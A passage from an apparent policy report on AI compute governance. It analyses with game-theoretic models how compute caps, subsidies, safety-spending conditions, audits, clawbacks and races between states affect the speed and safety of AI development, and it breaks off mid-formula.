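Users who face a limit in one place look for compute elsewhere. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying its best chips, imports of those chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. New data centres there rented computing power to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not act clearly against this until three years after the 2023 rules.

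Better algorithms weaken a limit even if everyone obeys it, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. BlueDot Impact cites a halving every eight months, but the decline may be much faster. That rate is close to the slow end of the estimates Barnett collects, which range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. To keep the same capability out of reach for two years, a government would have to lower its cap to a ninth of the original level at the slow rate, and to 1/3,600 at the fast one. Because the range is so wide, a government could not know how quickly to lower the cap.

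A fixed cap can still slow the leading developers even as better algorithms weaken it. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A fixed cap leaves only the threefold gain, which reduces the number of times effective compute doubles each year by slightly more than half. If algorithms instead improve sixtyfold a year, the cap reduces that number by only about a quarter. A fixed cap is therefore better for slowing the race than for preventing developers from reaching a particular capability.

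Limits tied to training size also miss other routes to a dangerous model. A developer can give an existing model more compute when it answers, or spread one training run over many clusters that each fall below the limit. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has copied such a model, a cap on training does little to contain it.

Barnett concludes that governments are losing the power to restrain AI and should prepare now, even if they do not want restraint yet. The argument is strongest for irreversible changes, such as the spread of better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. Barnett classifies other obstacles, including company lobbying and states' refusal to accept inspections, as reversible. AI chips and the factories that make them are also still concentrated enough for limits on hardware to be feasible.

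Barnett gives no date by which governments must act and argues that they may not recognise the point of no return. This uncertainty supports cheap preparations, such as recording who owns large clusters and requiring every large owner to report its use, whether or not it rents out its chips. It is a weaker argument for a cap today, because a cap costs far more and would start to become less effective immediately.

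## Attaching safety conditions to compute access

A government that does not cap compute can still set terms for access to the chips, land or power it controls. It might require a developer to use part of its compute for safety, admit outside testers or report its strongest internal models. How much the government can demand depends mostly on how easily the developer can get compute elsewhere.

### What a voluntary offer can buy

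Take the plain contest, in which developers care only about winning. Suppose a government pays a share g of a developer's compute bill if the developer spends a share φ of its compute on safety. Only 1 − φ of each chip-hour then goes to performance, while the developer pays r(1 − g) for the whole hour. An hour of performance compute therefore costs it:

**r(1 − g) ÷ (1 − φ)**

Without the offer, that hour costs r. The developer accepts only if the subsidy covers the full cost of the safety compute (g ≥ φ).

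With two developers, a prize of 100 and a compute price of 1, each developer buys 25 units of performance compute. If g and φ are both 20 percent, performance compute still costs 1, so each developer buys the same 25 units. Each also buys 6.25 units of safety compute, and the government pays a fifth of each developer's bill for 31.25 units, or 6.25. The government therefore pays the market price for the safety compute and does not slow the race. If all of OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute for 2026 went to performance, the same offer would cost the government $12.5 billion a year for that company alone.

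A more generous offer speeds up the race. If g rises to 30 percent, performance compute costs 0.875 and each developer buys 28.6 units. If g falls to 10 percent, performance compute costs 1.125 and both developers refuse the offer.

Both refuse, even though each would still expect a profit of 25 if they accepted together. At a price of 1.125, each would buy 22.2 units and spend 25, as before. But if only one accepts, it expects a profit of 22 and the one that refuses expects 28.

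A government can avoid this problem if developers cannot get compute on other terms. It could then require a 20 percent safety share and pay nothing. Performance compute would cost 1.25 per unit, and each developer would buy 20 units of it and 5 units of safety compute, with its profit unchanged. The safety share would be the same as under the voluntary offer, but each developer would buy a fifth less performance compute. If developers can get compute without the terms at a 20 percent higher price, they will accept a safety share of up to one sixth.

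Early grid connections may give a government this kind of bargaining power. By the estimate given earlier, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late costs its owner about $550 million, so an owner facing a year's wait should accept terms that cost up to that much to connect immediately.

Developers that value safety for their own reasons will accept a smaller subsidy. If an extra hour of safety compute is worth half its price to them, a 10 percent subsidy is enough to get them to spend 20 percent of their compute on safety, and the government pays half as much for the same 6.25 units. But a developer that already spends a fifth of its compute on safety can take the 20 percent subsidy without changing that share. The subsidy is then an ordinary discount, which the developer uses to buy 31.25 units of performance compute instead of 25. A government therefore needs to know how much safety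 compute developers already use, and pay only for additional safety compute.

### Requiring a safety share from every developer

Gan calculates what happens when three racing labs all have to devote more compute to safety. The last column shows the risk if the labs also followed the best common rule on capability research.

| Required safety share | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule |
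|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in the safety share lowers risk by 21 points, but the labs also race harder because more safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. At a 25 percent safety share, they put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers.

Safety learning also has diminishing returns in this model, so multiplying the safety share by five speeds up learning by only about 62 percent. A common limit on capability research that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months results in a lower risk, 47 percent, with no increase in the safety share.

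Unlike in Gan's model, a required safety share slowed developers in the plain contest, cutting performance compute by a fifth. Developers in the plain contest pay for every chip-hour and have no customers, so safety work makes performance more expensive. Gan's labs have a fixed stock of compute and can take the hours for safety work from those used to serve customers. Real developers buy their compute but can also cut service to customers, so a required safety share may or may not slow them. A government that wants both more safety work and slower development should also limit capability research.

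In a separate paper on a single regulated developer, Gan compares how much service customers lose when the compute is taken from them and when it is taken from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service directly. Taking it from research delays better models and the point when research ends and its chips become available to customers. With the baseline numbers, taking compute from customers sacrifices less service if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too.

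The answer also depends on how much of its compute a developer uses for capability research. When that share is above about 64 percent, cutting capability research causes so little delay that it is the better source of compute whatever happens afterwards. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. Some of that is safety and other internal work, but a company like Anthropic should probably still take the compute from capability research.

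The choice of rule matters fairly little when customers may lose only a small share of their services. If they may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff period, taking all the safety compute from them and using it early comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested. As the permitted loss grows, customers have less compute to spare and the case for cutting research gets stronger.

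Faster safety progress does not end a race by itself either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it lets two firms sustain a safe joint pace under a wider range of conditions, but they still race when the danger is low enough. It reduces what a firm gains from racing ahead, but also makes racing less dangerous.

For everyday failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, minimum standards look more straightforward. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that they raise safety investment whether they apply to the model's provider or to the firms that use it. Very strict standards cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks.

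### Rewards and penalties

A government can reward safe developers with compute or penalise unsafe ones by withholding it. A family of simple race models helps compare the two. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts with two developers, each of which follows or ignores safety procedures. An unsafe developer moves k times as fast as a safe one and always beats it, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains.

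If both are safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish k times sooner, so each gets k times as much per unit of time, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Both do better by being safe when:

**risk of a setback > 1 − 1 ÷ k**

But developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more on average against both kinds of opponent. A safe developer earns half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns k times the whole prize against a safe opponent and k times half of it against an unsafe one, again multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Safety spreads only when:

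**risk of a setback > 1 − 1 ÷ 3k**

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they tend to become unsafe, so regulation can help. Above 78 percent, they choose safety without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation is harmful in the model because it slows progress that is worth the risk.

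The 33 percent threshold is far too high for the disasters discussed in this report because the calculation includes developers' gains and losses but not the harm to everyone else. The result holds when developers share the setback among themselves, but that harm is still left out. A 10 percent risk of a disaster that kills bystanders would plainly justify regulation. Still, the result is useful for showing that incentives matter only where developers would not be safe without them.

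Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) added rewards and penalties in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A safe developer can give up some of its own speed to speed up another safe developer or slow down an unsafe one. Rewards lower the second threshold to 1 − (1 + b − c) ÷ 3k, where b is the speed the recipient gains and c is the speed the giver loses. With k at 1.5, b at 3 and c at 1.5, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent.

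Penalties worked at least as well as rewards across most of the range where regulation can help. A penalty strong enough to stop an unsafe developer worked across the whole range, even when it slowed the punisher just as much. But efficient penalties also suppressed risk-taking in cases where it is beneficial in the model, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown, and penalties when a government can tell early that it is high.

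Rewarding safe developers with compute also speeds them up, so the race may become safer but faster, much as it did with the generous offer in the plain contest. If a government wants a slower race, withholding compute from unsafe developers works better.

In the models, developers reward and punish one another, and there is no government. Developers that accept rewards without giving any do best, so the rewarding strategy stays rare. A government would not have this problem because it is not in the race, but it would still have to know how dangerous a technology is before many people use it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this research, concludes that simple rewards or sanctions are not a full solution while data on the risk are scarce.

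### Paying the auditors

Someone has to check whether a developer has kept to its terms, and how a government pays for the checking can determine whether it happens. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that a government licenses to oversee AI companies. Each regulator either works hard, at a cost of 1, and catches unsafe companies 60 percent of the time, or does almost nothing, at no cost, and catches none. The companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be.

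A bounty pays the auditor 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, always pays 1.2 but takes the money back if the auditor misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows the auditor's profit when companies behave well only if someone is watching.

| Auditor's choice | Companies' response | Profit under a bounty | Profit under a vigilant incentive |
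|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | Safe | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Does almost nothing | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |

Under a bounty, a good auditor deters the unsafe behaviour it is paid to catch, so it stops trying and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, careful auditing is profitable as long as the fee exceeds its extra cost.

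This depends on the government finding the failures the auditor missed. If it finds only half of them, an idle auditor keeps 0.6 on average, more than the 0.2 it would earn by working. The fee would then have to exceed 2. So a government cannot hand all inspection to private firms and close its own testing team.

Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of around 60 percent works best in their model, because higher rates also deter risks that are worth taking under the model's assumptions. They give more weight to reducing risk when AI systems could greatly harm outsiders, so for catastrophic risks a government should want the highest detection rate it can get.

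### Terms that governments have set or considered

Most terms attached to public compute so far serve other aims, like EuroHPC's publication rule or the five tests in Britain's Data Centre Covenant.

A plan for adding safety to such terms has existed since at least 2022, when the British government asked for evidence on its compute policy. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a response from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed that if the UK set up a public compute fund, it should review more strictly how applicants for larger allocations would foresee and prevent harm. Reviewers would weigh this alongside scientific merit.

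A programme could, for example, require nothing extra from a group that wants 10,000 chip-hours, a written risk assessment at 1 million, and outside testing of the finished model at 10 million. This keeps paperwork away from small projects, which are mostly harmless.

Heim and Anderljung also suggested that the fund host finished models and let people use them online without downloading them. The fund could then monitor their use and block dangerous requests, so its control would continue after training ended. Both ideas suit academic users but would not reach the leading developers.

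In January 2025, President Biden issued an order for much larger sites, offering federal land for AI data centres on terms that included evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked it that July, when he issued his own order on faster permits, before anyone had time to build a large site under Biden's terms. Developers planning data centres over several years and governments that want the safety work cannot rely on terms that the next president can cancel.

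The most detailed proposal for enforceable terms is not about the safety of models at all. It comes from a research institute critical of large technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would first repeal federal subsidies for data centres, then attach strict terms to any that remain. These cover wages, clean energy, electricity costs, executive pay and monthly disclosure. The enforcement rules would work just as well for safety:

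- Companies repay support automatically, in proportion to how far they have broken the terms.
- Independent records prove compliance, and a company's own word does not count. Wage records would show how many jobs a site created, for instance, and audited utility invoices would show who paid for its power.
- Limits and penalties apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together.
- Repeat offenders lose their support, repay it with interest and cannot apply again.

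AI Now Institute cites the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The law barred companies from using the subsidy to buy back their own shares, but they could still buy back shares with other funds while receiving it. The Department of Commerce only encouraged them not to. Similarly, a developer that receives cheap chips for safety work can shift its own chips from safety to improving performance.

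The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses model safety more directly but does not involve compute. According to Gan, the six companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. It says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

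A signatory that ignores the Accord loses no chips, site or grid connection. Governments could change that without writing new safety standards, by reserving subsidies or early grid connections for companies whose outside auditor confirms that the controls work. In Gan's model, audits that made safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their original speed. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

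### Tax credits and relabelled research

A government can also subsidise safety work through the tax system. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 American credit for rare-disease drugs. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel hopes for the same effect when a research director decides which team gets the next group of chips. He also suggests tax credits for customers who use safety-certified AI systems, and priority for certified companies in government purchasing.

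In the plain contest, such a credit would have no effect, because a developer that cares only about winning won't buy safety compute at any positive price. The credit does work in the model of Jensen and colleagues, where a disaster would destroy the prize. The table uses their worked case, with two developers and an initial 64 percent chance of no disaster. It compares a half-price offer that covers only safety compute with one that covers all compute because developers have labelled all their work as safety work.

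| Safety tax θ | What the half price covers | Chance of no disaster | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Safety compute only | 64% → 68% | +11% |
| 1.5 | All compute | 64% → 62% | +33% |
| 0.5 | Safety compute only | 64% → 70% | +7% |
| 0.5 | All compute | 64% → 67% | +47% |

Paying half the price of safety compute costs the government about 6 percent of the prize. Halving the price of all compute for one favoured developer cost about the same in the earlier example, and with θ at 1.5 it made the outcome slightly less safe. Restricting the subsidy to safety work is therefore much better value, provided developers actually use the compute for that work, although even then it does not slow the race. If they use the compute for other work and θ is high, the subsidy makes the outcome less safe.

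Arbel accepts that the most serious difficulty is distinguishing safety research from capability research, and notes that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. But he argues that companies would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to claim a modest credit, given how much they already spend on capabilities and how much they could damage their reputations.

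I don't find this reassuring, because a company wouldn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel its research. With a 20 percent credit, a company with Anthropic's research compute bill for 2025 could gain $82 million by relabelling a tenth of its research as safety work. Much of that work might honestly count as both safety and commercial research. For example, research that helps a model follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell.

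### What an inspector can check

A government should prefer conditions that an outsider can verify. Billing records show how many chip-hours a company used, but not whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or stronger. The table compares some possible conditions.

| Requirement | Evidence an inspector could use | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a set share of compute on safety | Usage logs, project plans, interviews with staff | Relabel capability research |
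| Limit the share spent on capability research | Usage logs, records of chips serving customers | Present research as customer service or safety work |
| Let outside testers examine each new model | Testers' own reports, dates of access | Use the strongest models only inside the company |
| Publish safety findings | The publications | Publish minor results and keep useful ones |
| Report the abilities of internal models every month | Test results that inspectors can repeat | Leave out a model or understate its abilities |

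The second requirement has an advantage over the first. A government that limits capability research can count every chip-hour as research unless the company shows that the hour served a customer or an approved safety project. Inspectors then need to examine only the exceptions the company claims.

Monthly reports on internal models could also help developers restrain one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can secretly exceed a joint pace until it deploys its new model. The longer deployment takes, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the two firms can sustain a safe pace only if a rival can respond soon enough. A government could speed up that response by making prompt reporting a condition of compute, provided that rivals learn enough from the reports to know whether anyone has pulled ahead.

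Safety conditions should set the required amount of safety work as a share of current compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to making future AI systems safe, over four years. Arbel says that its safety team ended up with 1 to 2 percent. Even if a company kept such a promise, the share going to safety would shrink as its total compute grew. If the total grows fourfold a year, an amount that starts at 20 percent of it is 5 percent after one year and just over 1 percent after two.

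### Developers with chips of their own

Terms that cover only the subsidised chips are easy to satisfy without doing any more safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours a year, 6 million of them for safety. A government gives it another 10 million on condition that half go to safety. The developer moves 5 million hours of its existing safety work to the new chips and uses the freed hours on its old chips for something else. It has met the terms, but it still does only 6 million hours of safety work and has 10 million more hours for everything else.

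The terms therefore have to cover the whole company, including its subsidiaries and the chips it rents. If the government instead required 5 million hours more than the company's average over the past two years, safety work would rise to 11 million hours. Using an average makes it harder for a company to lower its baseline by cutting safety work just before it applies, although a company that expects the offer early enough could still do so.

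Company-wide terms are also a bigger demand, and a leading developer can decline them. A free allocation of 5,000 chips will not persuade a company with more than a million to open its records. A university or start-up that depends on public compute will accept much stricter terms, so small programmes tend to regulate the users who matter least to the race. A government is more likely to get leading developers to agree if it controls something they cannot quickly replace, such as power at a large site.

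### Making a clawback large enough

A clawback is a rule that makes a company repay support if it breaks the terms. To deter a company that thinks only about money, the repayment has to satisfy:

**repayment ≥ gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection**

If a developer takes $1 billion for safety compute and spends it on performance, it gains $1 billion. At the 60 percent detection rate from Bova and colleagues' model, a requirement to repay the full sum would cost the developer $600 million on average, leaving it $400 million ahead. The repayment would have to be at least $1.67 billion to cancel the gain. One CHIPS Act rule lets the government recover up to the full amount of its support, which would be too little here. Exclusion from future support adds to the penalty, but only for a company that expects to need that support.

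The prospect of losing money may not deter a developer that expects to win an enormous prize. A penalty can also come too late. Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months, and a government could easily spend that long on an annual audit, a dispute and an appeal.

Instalments reduce both problems. A government can release compute one month at a time and stop as soon as a developer refuses inspectors or misses a test. The developer then loses chips during the race, when they are most valuable to it, and the government has less money to recover. This is easier with rented chips than with a tax credit or a grid connection, since few governments would switch off a working data centre. For sites and connections, a government could divide the capacity into stages and approve each stage only after the developer has met the terms of the previous one.

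## Allowing for the response of rival states

A government can set prices and terms only for developers within its reach. Some of their rivals are abroad, where another government influences the price of compute and may change it in response. The competition then has two levels. Companies compete for a commercial prize and take the price of compute as given. Their governments set that price, and they care who wins for both military and commercial reasons.

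### Two companies and two governments

Suppose one company in each country competes for a prize worth V, as in the plain contest. Company 1 pays r₁ per unit of compute and buys x₁, while company 2 pays r₂ and buys x₂. As before, each buys until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

**V · x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = r₁ and V · x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = r₂**

Dividing one equation by the other shows that r₁x₁ = r₂x₂, so the companies spend the same amount and the one with cheaper compute gets more of it. Adding the equations gives total compute of V ÷ (r₁ + r₂). Company 1 therefore buys:

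**x₁ = V · r₂ ÷ (r₁ + r₂)²**

Its chance of winning is r₂ ÷ (r₁ + r₂). The table uses a prize of 100, a cost of 1 per unit, and a subsidy that halves the price.

| | Company 1 buys | Company 2 buys | Total compute | Company 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Only state 1 subsidises | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 67% |
| Both states subsidise | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

If state 2 matches the subsidy, total compute doubles and the odds return to even.

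A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to a company, so it cancels out when the country's gains and losses are added up. The real cost to the country is the chips and power its company uses. If winning is worth W to the state, the national payoff is W times the chance of winning, minus the true cost of the company's compute, which is 1 per unit.

| | Winning is worth 100 to the state | Winning is worth 200 to the state |
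|---|---|---|
| Neither state subsidises | 25 | 75 |
| Only the home state subsidises | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| Only the rival subsidises | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Both subsidise | 0 | 50 |

Whether or not its rival subsidises, a state loses by subsidising if it values winning at 100, as its company does, and gains if it values winning at 200. But if both states value winning at 200, both subsidise and end up with 50 each, instead of the 75 each they would get if neither did.

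State 1 does best by setting a price of 2V/W − r₂. If the two states behave alike, each sets its company's price at V/W of the true cost, which is half when W is 200. The subsidy is larger when a state values winning further beyond what its company stands to earn.

This resembles a classic result in trade theory. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, explained why governments subsidise research in industries with a few large firms. A subsidy lets the home firm commit to more research, the foreign firm cuts back, and some of its profit moves to the home country. When both governments subsidise, the two countries together are worse off.

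That argument works only if the foreign firm responds by buying much less compute. In the contest between equals, halving one company's compute price cuts its rival's purchases by only 11 percent, so profit alone does not justify a subsidy in that case. A government that wants to subsidise its developers has to argue, mostly on security grounds, that a national win is worth more to the country than to the company.

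### Adding the risk of disaster

Now suppose that each unit of compute, in either country, adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each state D. To keep the companies' purchases as they were, assume they ignore this risk. Winning is again worth 200 to each state.

| | Home payoff if D is 300 | Home payoff if D is 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state subsidises | 55 | 25 |
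| Only the home state subsidises | 60 | 20 |
| Only the rival subsidises | 20 | −20 |
| Both subsidise | 10 | −50 |

When D is 300, a state gains by subsidising only if its rival does not. Matching a rival's subsidy leaves the state worse off, because the added danger and the expense of more chips outweigh the better odds of winning. Once D exceeds 600, which is three times the value of winning, a state loses by subsidising even if its rival does not subsidise.

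The example assumes that more compute makes a disaster more likely. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this is true only when the safety tax is high. A subsidy war speeds up development whether or not that assumption holds.

### Whether a shared danger restrains states

Researchers who model races between states disagree about whether the fear of disaster holds them back, and the disagreement mostly comes from their assumptions.

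*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that each state cuts safety work to the lowest workable level. In its model, safety work slows capability growth, and a state's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. But this payoff has no term for disaster, so the states in the model have no reason to be careful in the first place.

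Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes the risk of a disaster and still finds that it does not deter states from deploying first. Suppose a new system has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster whoever deploys it. Winning is worth 100 if there is no disaster, and each state loses 1,000 if there is one. A state that deploys first expects 60 − 400, or −340. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −400. Deploying is better by 60, and would be even if the loss from a disaster were a million, because the state faces the same risk of that loss whether it or its rival deploys.

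Tan calls the conditions under which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the potential damage from a disaster grows. Smaller disasters would not work as warnings either, because they would not change the value of winning. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or sharing the prize so that states lose less by coming second. Both would be hard to enforce between states.

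The result depends on the danger being the same whether or not a state waits. If waiting makes disaster even slightly less likely, the size of the disaster can change the state's decision. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of disaster from 40 to 35 percent, perhaps because the rival then feels less hurried. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, deploying gives −340 and waiting gives −350, so the state still deploys. If the loss is 2,000, deploying gives −740 and waiting gives −700, so the state waits.

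Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this in. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Four outcomes are possible:

| Name in the paper | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because each fears catastrophe more than losing |
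| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

States are most likely to race when they are nearly level and the winner gains a great deal. This is a reason for caution about measures that bring two states level, such as selling advanced chips to the one behind. A pause is more feasible when the winner gains less, or when there is moderate doubt about who could succeed.

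Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear a loss of control, but support this with open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh the risk. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pause and restart at any time, and the paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. At high levels of danger, racing is no longer an equilibrium, so a player that pauses alone can count to some extent on its rival's wish to survive. The states in Tan's model cannot pause and restart, because each chooses when to take a single irreversible step. AI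 development so far looks more like a series of adjustable steps, which favours the more hopeful models, but a final step that gave one state lasting control would fit Tan's model better.

### The case that restraint hands over the lead

The usual objection to raising the price of compute or imposing safety conditions at home is that a rival state will not do the same. The two-country contest partly supports this objection. If the home state alone taxes compute until its price doubles, its company's purchases fall from 25 to 11.1 and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 33 percent. The rival's company also buys less, 22.2 instead of 25, because it faces less competition.

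But if the rival state values winning at 200, it gains by responding with a subsidy. If it halves its company's price, that company buys 32 units, the home company buys 8, and the home company's chance of winning falls to 20 percent. Total compute is then 40, still below the original 50. A tax in one country can therefore slow the whole race and still cause that country to lose its lead.

Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

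There is also a safety argument for keeping the lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so a race led by them would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. If that is right, a government that gives up its lead for the sake of safety could increase that risk.

The American lead in models may be small. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, although private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

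### The case that the lead can survive

America's lead over China in compute is much larger than its lead in models. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Even if China had owned all the rest, these companies would have had about 2.4 times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the national lead in compute at about tenfold in 2025, worth one to two years of progress.

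The same essay estimates that the safety laws then under discussion, together with the next likely round, would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, which would shrink a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold. Chip exports matter far more. The essay cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales. The US government did approve large sales, but China let in few of the chips.

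These figures cover light rules about testing and disclosure. A tax or a required safety share could burden developers much more. The next table shows how long a developer's compute, growing fourfold a year, would take to recover from each measure, and compares this with a six-month lead. It assumes that the developer bears the full price rise, keeps its budget unchanged and faces a rival that does not slow down.

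| Measure in the home country only | Time to recover | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs rise 2% | 5 days | 3% |
| Compute price rises 10% | 25 days | 14% |
| A fifth of compute moves from performance to safety | 2 months | 32% |
| Compute price doubles | 6 months | 100% |

The objection is therefore weak against any tax now under discussion, but it is a strong reason not to double the price of compute unilaterally. The loss of progress would be somewhat smaller than the figures in the table, because research continues in the meantime.

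Arbel and Tokson challenge the idea of a lead more directly, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson also warn that each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response.

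Arbel and Tokson's argument would fail if AI systems soon improved themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months became permanent. They doubt this will happen, because returns to research usually diminish and the leader would still need more chips and power. Anyone who expects such a takeoff has more reason to take the objection seriously, at least for measures that would be in force during it.

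### How long one country can hold back

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after:

**ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months**

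A follower learns more slowly from the leader as the gap closes, so the leader can pause for longer than its lead before the follower catches up. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up, taking both figures from the AI Futures Project. For both to hold, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress has to come from the leader. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

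Whether restraint at home makes the world safer depends on when it slows development. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country while the follower races. In one column, the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive action. In the other column, the danger from the follower continues until it finishes too.

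| What the leader does | Danger ends with first finisher | Follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Holds research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Moves compute from customers until safety gets 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

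The ceiling gives the worst result in the middle column, although it sounds like the most careful rule. It slows the leader mainly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up, with equally dangerous systems and less safety knowledge. The table also shows how much the case for unilateral restraint depends on what happens after the leader finishes. If the follower's danger continues, no action by the leader alone brings the risk below 86 percent in these examples, though a much slower pace of research can bring it to 67 percent.

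A government can delay a rival from catching up by protecting research. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Chip export controls mostly slow the follower's own research. A government worried about its lead could therefore add security requirements to the safety conditions it attaches to cheap compute or early grid connections. Astral Codex Ten points out that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft.

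### What a joint limit would need

Both states in the contest would gain from restraint if they could rely on each other. If each values winning at 200 and both tax compute until its price doubles, each gets 87.5 instead of 75, because the odds stay even and both use fewer chips. But a state that secretly dropped its tax would get 111.1.

A joint tax would also be hard to verify, because a state could collect it openly and return the money through cheap electricity or research grants. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can trace subsidies, so a joint limit would probably have to restrict compute or its use directly.

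The AI Futures Project has proposed such an agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Gan asks when two governments would join such a pause and keep to it. The illustrative payoffs to each country, before the cost of monitoring, are:

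| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Home country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Home country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, and both end up with 1.0. With monitoring, a country that advances secretly may be found out in time for its rival to restart, which reduces its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce, and w the number of months in which a response would still be in time. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if:

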